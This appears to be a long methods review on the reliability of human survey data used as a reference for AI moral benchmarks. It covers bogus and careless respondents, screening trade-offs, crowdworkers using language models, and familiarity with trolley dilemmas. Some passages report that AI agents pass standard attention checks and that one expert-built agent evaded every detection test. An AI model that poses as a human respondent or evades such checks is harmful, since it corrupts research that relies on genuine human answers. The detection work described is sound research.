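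Before screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48% each, close to the actual result of about 50% to 48% for Trump. Screening made the vote estimate less accurate even when it improved the rest of the data.

Pew Research Center attributes this to two errors that had offset each other. The genuine respondents included too many Harris voters, and Pew's weights for this survey covered demographic traits but not party or past vote. The bogus respondents disproportionately claimed to have voted for Trump, and those who said "Yes" ten or more times favoured him by 30 points. Removing them exposed the excess of Harris voters.

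If the people flagged by the trap questions made up 18% of the weighted voters, they would have had to favour Trump by about 14 points to turn a three-point Harris lead into a tie. Pew doesn't think bogus respondents always lean Republican. In its earlier test, people who habitually answered "Yes" claimed to have voted for Joe Biden in 2020 by margins of 34 to 51 points. Pew suggests that many of them name whoever won.

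The explanation fits trap questions and prescreening better than it fits voter-file matching, which left a larger share of respondents who habitually answered "Yes" in the sample. Perhaps Harris voters were also more willing to give their details, or easier to match.

The same cancelling could happen in a moral survey. Suppose that 80% of US adults and 88% of genuine crowdworkers accept some act. If a fifth of the crowdworker sample answers at random, the survey result will be 0.8 × 88 + 10, or about 80%, which matches the public figure only by luck. If 50% of the public and 58% of genuine crowdworkers accept a different act, the same sample will give a result more than six points too high. A researcher who evaluated screening on the first item alone would decide against it.

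### How bad was Mechanical Turk?

Researchers noticed a sudden rise in nonsensical answers on Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2018. In 2020 Chmielewski and Kucker compared four waves of data from before, during and after that summer. During the summer and to some extent afterwards, more people failed checks on their answers, a standard personality test became less reliable, and well-established findings failed to replicate. Screening reduced these problems.

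Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, traced much of the problem to people who were not where they claimed to be. They checked the internet addresses of nearly 25,000 respondents from 38 surveys that had all asked for people in the United States. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of respondents had a foreign address or were hiding their location behind a virtual private server (a rented computer that passes on a user's traffic). The share had already been above 15% in April 2015.

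In one of these surveys, 17% of 576 people had such an address. About a quarter of those hiding their location failed at least one basic quality check, such as giving an age that matched their year of birth, compared with 3% of ordinary US respondents. Party and ideology correlated at 0.86 among the ordinary respondents but only 0.45 among those hiding their location. These results suggest that many of the people hiding their location were not American, although some Americans do so for privacy.

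The survey also contained an experiment in which people judged others' character from short descriptions. Flagged respondents reacted to changes in the descriptions only about 28% as strongly as other respondents did, which made the effects in the whole sample about 13% smaller. The experiment's main conclusions stayed the same.

Attention checks caught only some of the respondents with suspicious or uncertain addresses. In a second survey, 27% of respondents had such an address, and the share was still 17% after Kennedy and colleagues removed everyone who had failed either of two attention checks. A person in another country can read carefully and pass every check, so a researcher who needs Americans has to check location separately.

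### The claim that only 14 respondents were valid

Webb and Tangney (2022) report the most alarming figure in *Too Good to Be True*. They offered a mental health survey on Mechanical Turk to English speakers aged 18 to 24, and judged that at most 14 of 529 responses (2.6%) were valid data from real people.

| Requirement | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Right age and language | 193 | 336 |
| Passed a quiz about the consent form | 136 | 200 |
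| Finished the survey | 60 | 140 |
| Passed all three attention checks | 16 | 124 |
| Took at least 20 minutes | 47 | 77 |
| Gave sensible written answers | 63 | 14 |

Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, object that people who never qualified for a study are not participants in it. Of the 193 people removed at the first step, 71 were removed only for being 25 years old, an age that Amazon's filter had allowed. They also argue that the survey was far too long for its pay, roughly $6 for up to 50 minutes, and that bored people may have rushed or written odd answers. The failure rate on the attention checks was about 10%, no worse than in studies conducted in person.

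These objections are largely convincing. Of the 140 people who finished, 77 (55%) passed everything except the final check of written answers. That is close to the roughly 60% of unfiltered workers whom Cuskley and Sulik, citing other research, consider acceptable. But boredom doesn't easily explain why several of Webb and Tangney's respondents described themselves and their futures with the same phrases in the same order, including "lovable person" and "build a new home". This looks more like copying, or one person using several accounts. Webb and Tangney say that their experience does not measure the validity of Mechanical Turk data in general.

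Most of the evidence suggests that careless and fraudulent answers come from people rather than bots. Kennedy and colleagues ended both of their surveys with a test meant to stop bots, and only six respondents in the first survey and none in the second dropped out there. Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026) ran four studies over five years for *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the team showed people pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which is called a "brinjal" in India. Of the respondents with a history of poor data, 96% used the Indian names. The team also held video interviews with people whose answers had looked automated. One team member, Leib Litman, co-founded CloudResearch, which sells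 screening services, but the results from Kennedy and colleagues also suggest that bots are not the main problem.

### Comparing platforms

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, gave the same survey to about 500 people from each of five sources, none of which funded the study. To count as high-quality, a respondent had to pass at least four of five attention checks and meet several other conditions, such as having a unique location, spending at least three minutes on the survey, and saying that their data were good. The survey also asked the same question about green energy twice. Consistent respondents should give similar answers both times, so the correlation between the two answers should be near 1.

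| Source | High-quality respondents | Correlation between repeated answers | Cost per high-quality respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 68% | 0.87 | $1.90 |
| Mechanical Turk through CloudResearch | 62% | 0.87 | $2.00 |
| Qualtrics | 53% | 0.88 | $8.17 |
| Students | 53% | 0.69 | None (course credit) |
| Mechanical Turk directly | 26% | 0.54 | $4.36 |

Some of the remaining 32% of Prolific respondents were genuine. At least 98% of the Prolific sample passed each attention check, and people more often failed to meet the definition because they shared a location with someone, finished quickly or admitted to careless answers. The definition is strict, so the differences between sources are more informative than the percentages.

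The two Mechanical Turk samples came from the same marketplace but were screened differently. The direct sample had passed the usual filters of at least 100 completed surveys and a 95% approval rate, while CloudResearch blocked suspicious locations and admitted only workers it had vetted. This supports Cuskley and Sulik's view that researchers can get usable data from a poor platform if they screen well. Readers can therefore infer little about the quality of a benchmark's human answers from a paper that reports using Mechanical Turk workers but doesn't describe the screening.

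Bad answers can make unusual views look more common than they are, as with belief in conspiracy theories. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not true") to 5 ("definitely true"), the direct Mechanical Turk sample averaged 3.26, while the other four samples averaged between 2.43 and 2.61. Random answering would pull an average towards 3 but not past it, so either many of these workers tended to agree with whatever they read, or they believed more conspiracy theories.

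### What screening costs

Strict screening can make a sample less representative, because it may remove genuine people who read slowly, dislike writing or answer surveys between other tasks. If they hold different moral views from the people who remain, removing them biases the result for genuine respondents by $r \times d$, where $r$ is the share of genuine respondents removed and $d$ is the gap in opinion between those kept and those removed. For example, removing 20% of genuine respondents would shift the result by two points if the two groups differed by ten.

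Whether removing suspect respondents helps depends on the question. If 5% of genuine respondents hold a view and 8% of the sample habitually answers "Yes", removing the habitual answerers corrects an error of 7.6 points, much more than the two-point error the removal introduces. If genuine respondents are evenly divided, random answerers cause no error in the percentage, so removing them could do more harm than good, although they still weaken any effect the researcher wants to measure.

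It is hard to tell whom screening removes. In Pew's test, the share of people flagged by the trap questions was 22 percentage points higher among adults who said they were Hispanic than among white adults, but many of those flagged had probably lied about being Hispanic. The share flagged by prescreening was 13 percentage points higher among people with no more than a high school education than among college graduates, but some of them may have been genuine people who wrote poor answers to its open question. Douglas and colleagues found that 15% of the direct Mechanical Turk sample and 8% of the vetted one said they were Black. The vetting may have excluded Black workers, people who falsely claimed to be Black, or both. Weighting can restore a group's share of the sample, but not the views of the people removed by screening.

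A less strict rule can keep most genuine respondents. Cuskley and Sulik exclude only people who fail more than one attention check. Suppose an attentive person fails any one check 5% of the time, while a person clicking at random among five options fails it 80% of the time. With three checks, excluding people after one failure removes 14% of attentive people and 99% of random clickers. Excluding them after two failures removes under 1% of attentive people and 90% of random clickers.

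The checks also have to suit the problem. Someone who habitually answers "Yes" will pass a check that tells respondents to select "Yes" or "strongly agree". Webb and Tangney used this kind of check, as did Douglas and colleagues. Trap questions whose true answer is "No" catch these respondents. For a moral benchmark, a researcher could use both kinds of check, choose the exclusion rule before seeing any answers, and publish each model's score with and without the excluded people. If two models change places in the ranking, their order depends on the screening rule, and the researcher would need better human data to say which is closer to people's views.

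## Respondents who use language models, and automated respondents

A language model can answer a survey attentively and consistently, so its answers pass most of the checks that stop people who click at random. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, separate three ways in which such answers can enter a human sample:

- Help: a person takes the survey herself but asks a model for some of the answers, or for better wording.
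- Delegation: a person opens the survey and lets an agent complete it. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to read the pages, click and type.
- Automated accounts: agents belong to a panel and take its surveys over a long period with no person involved.

### Why the comparison becomes partly circular

Any bad answer damages a survey, but answers written by a model do particular damage when researchers use the survey to judge models. Part of the "human" reference is then model output, so the researchers are partly comparing a model with itself.

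Suppose 60% of people accept some act and the tested model accepts it in 90% of runs, a gap of 30 points. If 30% of the sample's answers come from that same model, the survey will report 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 90 = 69% acceptance, and the gap will appear to be 21 points. In general, if $h$ is the percentage among people, $m$ the model's percentage and $c$ the share of answers that come from a model like it, the measured gap is

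$$|m-[(1-c)h+cm]|=(1-c)\,|m-h|.$$

In the example, the distance score rises from 0.70 to 0.79 although neither the model nor the public has changed. Measured effects shift in the same way. If a detail moves people by 10 points and the model by 30, the sample will show an effect of 16 points, and the measured difference between the model and people will shrink from 20 points to 14.

Respondents may use a different model from the one the researcher is testing. If theirs accepts the act in $m'$ per cent of runs, the measured gap becomes

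$$|(1-c)(m-h)+c(m-m')|.$$

If respondents used a model that accepts the act in 30% of runs, the sample's figure would fall to 51% and the gap would widen to 39 points. If they used a model that always accepts it, the figure would rise to 72% and the gap would shrink to 18 points, which is smaller than if they had used the tested model itself.

Respondents' use of a model can also change how models rank. Suppose 60% of the public accepts the act, while model A accepts it in 90% of runs and model B in 40%. B is closer to the public, with a gap of 20 points compared with 30 for A. But if 30% of the survey answers come from A, the sample's acceptance rate rises to 69%, and A appears closer, with a gap of 21 points compared with 29 for B.

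A researcher who knew $c$ and $m'$ could correct the estimate by solving for $h$. She usually knows neither, but she can try several values. If 69% of the sample accepts the act and respondents' model accepts it in 90% of runs, the corrected estimate for the public is about 67% with $c$ = 10% and 60% with $c$ = 30%.

### People who ask for help

Mechanical Turk and Prolific both prohibited AI tools, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*, but many people have used them anyway. A widely repeated estimate comes from Veselovsky and colleagues, who in 2023 asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise text. They detected AI use with keystroke records and a program trained to recognise machine-written text, as Xu and Malkin (2026) explain in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. In their own survey about drones and privacy, Xu and Malkin looked for signs of AI use in people's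 typing, pasting and written answers.

Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked about 800 Prolific users whether they had ever used a model to help with open-ended survey questions. Zulkey (2024) described the results in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* before their paper appeared in 2025. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) reported in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that models had shaped answers in up to 45% of submissions to their laboratory's studies on Prolific.

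Two other studies of Prolific found less use of language models. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* flagged people who pasted text or typed too little to have produced their answers, then checked each case by hand. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they used AI in their work on the site.

| Study | Task | Date | What the researchers counted | Result |
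|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summarising text, Mechanical Turk | 2023 | Machine-like text and keystrokes | 33% to 46% of workers |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Crowdwork, with a request not to use models | 2025 | Estimated use | Up to 24% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Open-ended questions in Prolific surveys | Reported 2024, published 2025 | People who said they had used a model | 34% |
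| Rilla and colleagues, pilot | One page with an open-ended question, Prolific | Reported 2025 | Copying or pasting | 45% |
| Rilla and colleagues, main study | Same laboratory, with pasting blocked | Reported 2025 | Attempts to copy or paste | 4.7% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* | Three studies with 928 people, Prolific | May to July 2025 | Text the person could not have typed | About 9% |
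| Xu and Malkin | Open-ended questions about drones | July and August 2025 | Signs of help in at least one written answer | Under 10% on Prolific, over 80% on Mechanical Turk |
| *Hybrid Panels* | Work on Prolific in general | Reported 2026 | People who said they used AI | 27%, for minor changes of wording |

None of these figures is the $c$ in the formula. The 34% had used a model at some point, but fewer than 10% of the sample said they did so very often, so the share of answers involved must be much smaller than 34%. The 45% is an upper limit at best, because people also copy and paste for innocent reasons. A later version of the article, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, presents the 45% as the share of pilot participants who copied or pasted.

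Xu and Malkin's figure for Mechanical Turk is based on about 100 people, and they couldn't confirm which answers a model had written. They also counted anyone who seemed to have used a model for one written answer, even to correct the grammar. Someone who believes euthanasia is wrong and asks a model to tidy up her explanation still gives her own view, unlike someone who asks the model what to think, or what people generally think, and submits the reply. Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that people most often wanted help expressing their thoughts, so the share of moral judgments that come from models is probably well below the share of texts that models have written or edited.

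Some use of language models also goes unnoticed. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen model-written answers in their data. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, so newer researchers may be missing some cases. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

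In the survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, people who were male, Black, Republican, college-educated or new to Prolific were more likely to report using language models. This could distort comparisons of a model with different parts of the public. If the tested model supplied 20% of Republicans' answers and 5% of Democrats', a true gap of 30 points from each group would appear as 24 points for Republicans and 28.5 for Democrats. The model would seem closer to Republicans only because it had supplied more of their answers.

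### Written answers and moral ratings

Most of this evidence concerns written answers, whereas many moral benchmarks ask people to choose an option or a number. A model can save respondents the effort of writing a paragraph, but clicking "4" on a seven-point scale is quicker than asking a model which number to click. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, notes in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that open questions are easy to copy into a chatbot, and the review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts text-rich tasks at the highest risk. Benchmarks that ask crowdworkers to write scenarios, rules or reasons are therefore more exposed to language-model use than those that collect ratings.

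Respondents' written reasons need particular care because models write about moral subjects differently from people. Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared model-written answers with answers people gave before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The people's answers were more concrete and emotional, and used more dehumanising language about Black Americans and both political parties, while the models' answers were more neutral and abstract. A sample with many model-written reasons would therefore make the public look calmer than it is, and make a model's detached style look more typical of people.

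Language models can also influence ratings. Many of the Prolific users who reported using AI said they did so when instructions were unclear, and a long moral dilemma can be hard to follow. This help is difficult to detect because a respondent can read a chatbot's opinion on her phone and then click a number without typing or pasting anything. None of the studies in the table measured how often this happens.

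It is debatable whether an answer formed in this way is always contaminated. The same review raises the question of when researchers should accept AI use as a normal part of how people respond. If someone regularly discusses moral problems with a chatbot and comes to agree with its answers, those opinions are now hers, and a survey of current opinion should include them. But if she copies a chatbot's answer to finish sooner, the survey records an opinion she may not hold.

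### Surveys handed to an agent

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI agent could pass standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials, according to the abstract in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). This shows that an agent can take surveys without being caught by these checks, but it doesn't show how common such agents are among respondents.

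The best independent evidence on how many survey respondents are AI agents comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on several agents. Five tests worked well, including one that checked for unnaturally fast or evenly paced typing and one that hid an instruction in transparent text that software can read but people can't see. Of the people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, while every commercial agent with simple instructions did.

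The team then gave the survey to samples of between 76 and 205 people from seven online sources. The share who failed was:

- 6% on Prolific;
- 9% on Verasight;
- 11% on CloudResearch Connect;
- 12% on Cint Theorem;
- 14% on Clickworker;
- 20% on Qualtrics;
- 41% on Mechanical Turk, recruited through CloudResearch.

The failure rate on Prolific was not significantly higher than among people tested in person. Some of those who failed elsewhere may have been people who looked up or pasted answers, so the figures are not counts of agents. If every failed response came from the tested model, a 30-point gap between the model and people would appear as about 28 points on Prolific and 18 on Mechanical Turk.

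Zhang and colleagues also asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who passed gave 1.04. The Mechanical Turk sample averaged 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After the team removed those who failed, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. Suspect answers can therefore greatly change a moral rating. But people who use AI to answer surveys probably approve of doing so, whether or not the AI chose the rating, so the shift could be much smaller on questions about euthanasia or lying.

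An agent could have escaped all of these tests, since one expert who knew them and could practise on the survey built an agent that the team never detected. That agent cost $6.23 per survey, while the survey paid $1, which gives some protection for now. But Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, found that freely available agents could complete a survey for little more than the price of electricity, which weakens the argument that agents will stay rare.

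### Accounts with no person behind them

An agent that runs its own panel account has a harder task than one that fills in a single form. Rothschild and colleagues point out that companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch track each member's identity, device and behaviour from survey to survey. An agent would have to build a credible history and avoid the patterns that appear when many accounts behave alike. Rothschild and colleagues argue that Westwood never tested whether an agent could do this.

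The prevalence studies can't distinguish people who delegate their surveys from automated accounts, because a test inside a survey may reveal that an agent is answering but not whether a person started it. There is therefore no separate estimate of automated accounts. Zhang and colleagues judged that the sign-up procedures of platforms with low failure rates seem to prevent anyone from running many agents at once. The distinction matters for a moral benchmark mainly because a person who delegates her own surveys adds one false respondent to a sample, while someone with hundreds of automated accounts could supply a large part of it.

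### The dispute over how much has already happened

Westwood called the threat "potentially existential" for unsupervised online surveys. In February 2026, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues extended the warning to online experiments in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* They suggested that bots might already be present in one of their own Prolific datasets, based partly on patterns in response times. They later accepted, in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, that a critic, Chetverikov, had convincingly shown this evidence to be insufficient. They kept the general warning because they had made working bots for three kinds of experiment just by prompting a model.

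Westwood and Samuel Frederick replied to Van der Stigchel and colleagues with an audit of one platform, based on typing speed and pasting, and concluded that contamination was "real and substantial". Rothschild and colleagues objected that Westwood's work and the audit confused getting help from a language model with delegating answers to one and with automated accounts. They also said the audit gave no sign of having used the usual deterrents, so its contamination rate was probably higher than a typical researcher would see. They added that nobody could check the claims, because Westwood had withheld his agent's code and the audit did not include its questionnaire, sampling method or analysis. The journal that had published the other papers rejected Rothschild and colleagues' reply in May 2026. Gordon, one of the reply's five authors, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise the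 company.

The objection about confusing different problems is sound, because a paragraph pasted from a language model doesn't show that an agent took the survey or that a model supplied the respondent's other answers. But the objection doesn't show that contamination is rare.

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues tried to measure directly how common AI agents are among survey respondents in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, they flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The preprint's abstract instead describes 13 samples from 10 platforms, and gives 11% to 16% for Mechanical Turk and 1% or less for every other platform.

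Even the flagged responses did not look like the work of language models, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas AI agents outperformed people on nearly every measure in the same survey. Gordon attributes the flagged responses to old-fashioned scripted bots. Such bots would distort an agreement score the way other random answers do. If they made up 16% of a sample, the 30-point gap in the earlier example would grow to 31.6 points instead of shrinking.

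Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors, including Gordon. It also created the detection tool, which in a trial correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by agents and all 124 completed by people. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to take part, told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome and that nobody could verify the claims because outside researchers had no access to the tool. The stake is evident in *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), an open letter from Prolific's chief executive that cites the study alongside a promise to pay customers twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an agent.

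Westwood's objection about access is strong, and it resembles the complaint about his own code. Gordon has invited him to run his agent against Prolific's checks, which would test one agent but would not let others inspect the tool. The trial also used only five agents, one of them built by Prolific, so it provides little evidence about agents designed to avoid detection.

Independent results from Zhang and colleagues support part of the Prolific study. Both studies found few suspect responses on Prolific and many on Mechanical Turk, but their results differ for the platforms in between, where Zhang and colleagues found failure rates of 9% to 20%. The most likely explanation is that Zhang and colleagues' tests also flagged some people who pasted text or looked up answers, while Prolific's tool checked only for automated activity. If so, delegation was still uncommon on most platforms in early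 2026, and help was the more frequent problem. Gordon and his co-authors considered differences in the quality of human answers a bigger problem than delegation or help.

### How far random invitation protects a panel

Probability panels are well protected against large numbers of agents. Pew Research Center's panel is invitation-only, and each member has a single account. Members receive about $11 per survey and take fewer than two surveys a month, so an agent could earn its owner about $22 a month. Pew calculates that on opt-in sites, five fake accounts could in theory earn $30,000 a month if each completed 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece.

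These rules limit the number of accounts, but they don't control what members do while answering, and Pew acknowledges that members could use AI. A member might ask a chatbot to explain a question about embryo research and then adopt its opinion. Members have little reason to do this on easy multiple-choice questions, so the rate is probably low, though Pew gives no estimate. If 5% of a panel's answers came from the tested model, a 30-point gap between the model and people would appear as 28.5 points, which is small compared with the panel's other errors.

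Researchers can be fairly confident that the answers in older datasets came from people. Those behind OpinionQA, ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101 date from 2021 or earlier, when few people had access to a capable chatbot. But older answers may no longer match what people think on subjects where opinion has since changed.

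## Experienced survey takers and familiar moral dilemmas

A survey taker can be human, honest and attentive and still have seen the question before. Researchers call participants non-naive if they have met the same task, or a similar one, before. Crowdworkers can take part in studies for years, and researchers keep reusing a few well-known moral dilemmas, so many of the people who judge a trolley case have probably judged one already. This could change a person's answer in four ways:

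- Memory: she repeats her earlier answer or, if she saw a different version of the case, tries to be consistent with what she said then.
- Guessing the hypothesis: she works out what the researchers are comparing, and helps or resists them.
- Reflection: she has thought the case through since, and has changed her mind or become surer of it.
- Reading: she has come across the case in a book, a course or an online discussion and knows the usual verdicts.

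Participants who remember a dilemma from an earlier study can shrink the effect a new study measures. Suppose that 80% of newcomers accept diverting the trolley in the switch case and 25% accept pushing the man in the footbridge case, a drop of 55 points. If one participant in ten repeats the answer she gave earlier to the other case, acceptance will be 74.5% and 30.5%, and the drop will shrink to 44 points. Participants who guess the hypothesis could make the drop larger or smaller. Having thought or read about the dilemmas before could also change how many people accept each act.

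### A small group takes most of the studies

A small share of Mechanical Turk workers did much of the work. Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, examined records from TurkPrime, a company that helped researchers run studies on the site. About 85,000 US workers were active each year, and more than half of them were new. The busiest 5.7% of workers, fewer than 5,000 people, completed 42% of the jobs, while the 72% who had done fewer than 1,000 jobs completed 12%.

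Researchers skewed their samples further toward experienced survey takers by screening for quality. Many studies, including NormBank, admitted only workers who had completed at least 100 jobs. About 35% of workers had not completed that many.

Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, estimated the size of the pool with a method that ecologists use to count fish. If two surveys recruit independently, the share of the second survey's participants who also took the first shows how much of the pool the first survey reached. In spring 2015, one survey attracted 9,950 workers, another attracted 3,014, and 1,839 people took both. The estimated pool is therefore

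$$\frac{9{,}950\times 3{,}014}{1{,}839}\approx 16{,}300.$$

Stewart and colleagues used data from 114,460 sessions at seven laboratories and estimated that an average laboratory could reach only about 7,300 workers in any three months, and that half of them would leave within about seven months. Of the workers they tracked, 36% had taken part in studies at more than one of the laboratories.

Robinson and colleagues counted between 15,000 and 30,000 active US workers in a typical month. The two results are compatible because a laboratory reaches only workers who pass its filters and notice its studies. The fish-counting method also tends to underestimate the total when the busiest workers take both surveys.

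In *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016) cite a sample described by Rand and colleagues in which the average worker had completed 1,500 jobs, 300 of them academic studies. Stewart and colleagues note that many workers report having taken part in common kinds of experiment, such as trolley problems.

More precise figures exist for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In data that Bialek and Pennycook (2017) compiled for *The cognitive reflection test is robust to multiple exposures*, 60% of the Mechanical Turk workers in two studies had seen at least one of the questions before, compared with 22% to 25% of undergraduates in three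 other studies.

No comparable figures seem to be available for Prolific. Experienced survey takers may be overrepresented there too, because first-come, first-served recruitment favours people who check the site often. Some may also have moved to Prolific as Mechanical Turk closed.

### What repetition does to results

In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (2015), Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues tested how repeating a task changes its results. People who had completed 12 psychology tasks online repeated them a few days, a week or a month later, some with the same version of a task and others with a different one. The average effect fell from 0.82 standard deviations to 0.63, a drop of 23%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*. A researcher would need almost 70% more people to detect the smaller effect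 as reliably.

The drop was largest among people who saw a different version the second time. This fits the memory explanation, but Chandler's team had no direct evidence of the cause. Because the same people answered both times, existing differences between experienced and inexperienced participants can't explain the drop.

Experience may also change how people treat each other in experiments. In cooperation games, players typically choose between keeping money and doing something that benefits the group. Stewart and colleagues, citing Rand and colleagues and Mason and colleagues, report that cooperation in these games declined on Mechanical Turk. They suggest that workers may have had too much experience or learned from earlier games. This decline is weaker evidence than the results from repeated tasks, because the mix of workers was also changing.

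The results for the Cognitive Reflection Test are more reassuring. In Bialek and Pennycook's data on 2,494 people, those who had seen the questions before got 55% right, and the others got 34%. Yet scores were just as closely related to other answers among experienced people as among newcomers. Only three of 23 correlations differed significantly between the two groups, and all three were stronger among experienced people. The correlation between test scores and judgments of incest was −0.29 among newcomers and −0.19 among experienced people, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

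Experienced participants can therefore give different answers on average from other participants, even when the relationships between answers are the same in both groups. This makes experienced participants less of a problem for studying whether reflective people judge a dilemma differently from others than for estimating how many people accept the act.

The higher scores may not come from practice. In *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018) examined 14,053 workers who took the test up to 25 times and found that each repetition added only 0.024 correct answers on average. At that rate, a worker would need about 26 repetitions to gain the 0.6 correct answers that separated Bialek and Pennycook's two groups, but most of their experienced participants had probably seen the test at most three times. As Bialek and Pennycook suggest,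 people who reason well may take more studies. The same uncertainty affects any comparison between experienced and inexperienced workers, including the best one available for trolley cases.

### Direct tests on trolley cases

Robinson and colleagues gave trolley cases to crowdworkers with different amounts of experience. Workers in one sample had each completed fewer than 50 jobs, while those in another had passed the usual filters for completed jobs and approval rate. Willingness to sacrifice one person for five was lower in the footbridge case than in the switch case, by 73.5 percentage points among the inexperienced workers and 48.4 points among those who had passed the filters.

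With about 250 people in each sample, half of them judging each case, chance would produce a difference of more than about 17 points at most one time in twenty. The 25-point difference is therefore probably real, and it is large enough to affect claims about models. If US adults react as the inexperienced workers did, a model whose acceptance drops by 50 points would match the standard sample almost exactly, but its drop would be more than 23 points smaller than the public's.

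It is less clear that experience caused the difference. Robinson and colleagues selected people by the number of jobs they had done, not by whether they had seen a trolley case before, and people who stay on the site for years may have judged such cases differently from the start. Careless answers could also shrink the drop, but for carelessness to explain the whole difference, about a third of the standard sample would have had to answer without reading while all the newcomers read carefully. Litman, one of the four researchers, co-founded CloudResearch, so an independent replication would be valuable.

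Philosophers also know these cases well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported in 2012 and 2015 that the order in which philosophers read moral cases influenced their judgments, and that training, expertise and reflection did not remove such biases. Knowing a dilemma well therefore doesn't guarantee a stable answer to it. But a crowdworker may only have clicked through the same dilemma several times, rather than studied ethics for years as professional philosophers have.

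There is even less evidence on students. For *Do Moral Judgments in Moral Dilemmas Make One More Inclined to Choose a Medical Degree?*, researchers in Bucharest gave switch and footbridge cases to high school students and first-year medical students. They collected the answers in the first three weeks of the academic year to limit the influence of medical ethics teaching, so the study doesn't show how much an ethics course would have changed the answers.

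A better test would have a randomly chosen half of a group of newcomers judge a trolley case, then give the case to everyone a month later. Searches have found no such study. So far, the evidence that familiarity changes answers to sacrificial dilemmas is mainly one comparison, which can't show whether practice changed people's answers or whether the kind of people who get that practice would have answered differently anyway.

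### Whether a practised answer is a worse answer

Someone might object that a considered answer to a familiar dilemma is as much a human judgment as a first reaction. Many people misread a strange case the first time or overlook something important. A nurse's opinion on euthanasia is no less valid because she has thought about it for years, and a developer who wants a model to follow people's considered views might even prefer her answer to a newcomer's.

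This is a good objection to throwing out experienced participants' answers as bad data, but it depends on their having considered the case, and people can become familiar with a question without thinking about it much. Meyer and colleagues found that the small improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test came entirely from the minority who kept spending time on the questions. If moral dilemmas work similarly, most repeat participants are giving a remembered or habitual answer. A researcher who wants considered judgments should ask people to take their time and explain their reasons, rather than rely on experience to make them reflective.

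If most US adults have never judged a footbridge case, answers from people who have judged several can't show how US adults respond to one, however carefully considered those answers are. A paper could still report that a model agrees with these participants, as long as it describes them as experienced survey takers.

The distinction matters less for abortion, divorce or the death penalty. Most adults have heard these debated many times outside surveys, so an extra survey question is unlikely to change their views much. Familiarity is a bigger concern for artificial cases that people seldom encounter outside research and teaching.

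### Ways to deal with familiarity

The easiest step is to ask participants, after they have answered, whether they had seen the case before. Bialek and Pennycook recommend also asking where, with options such as earlier studies, popular media and school or university. This helps to distinguish practice in earlier studies from reading about the case. They cite research by Haigh which found that, among people who already knew the Cognitive Reflection Test, 31% had seen it in popular media and 22% in a course. A researcher can then compare a model with newcomers and experienced participants separately, although each group will be smaller and its figures less precise.

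Some people forget what they have seen. *Brain power* (Boyes, 2016) quotes a warning from Chandler's team that self-reports miss some repeat participants, including some whose earlier participation especially affected their behaviour. The team also suggests using larger samples. These make a weakened effect easier to detect but don't restore its original size, so they wouldn't correct a comparison with a model.

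New scenarios avoid the problem of familiarity more directly. More experienced workers score better on the original Cognitive Reflection Test questions, but not on new questions with the same structure. For moral judgments, *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* offers dilemmas based on historic events. In one of its studies, each participant received one of three sets of dilemmas, all of which included the same familiar case. The three groups judged that case alike, so differences in their judgments of the other dilemmas were unlikely to come from differences between the groups.

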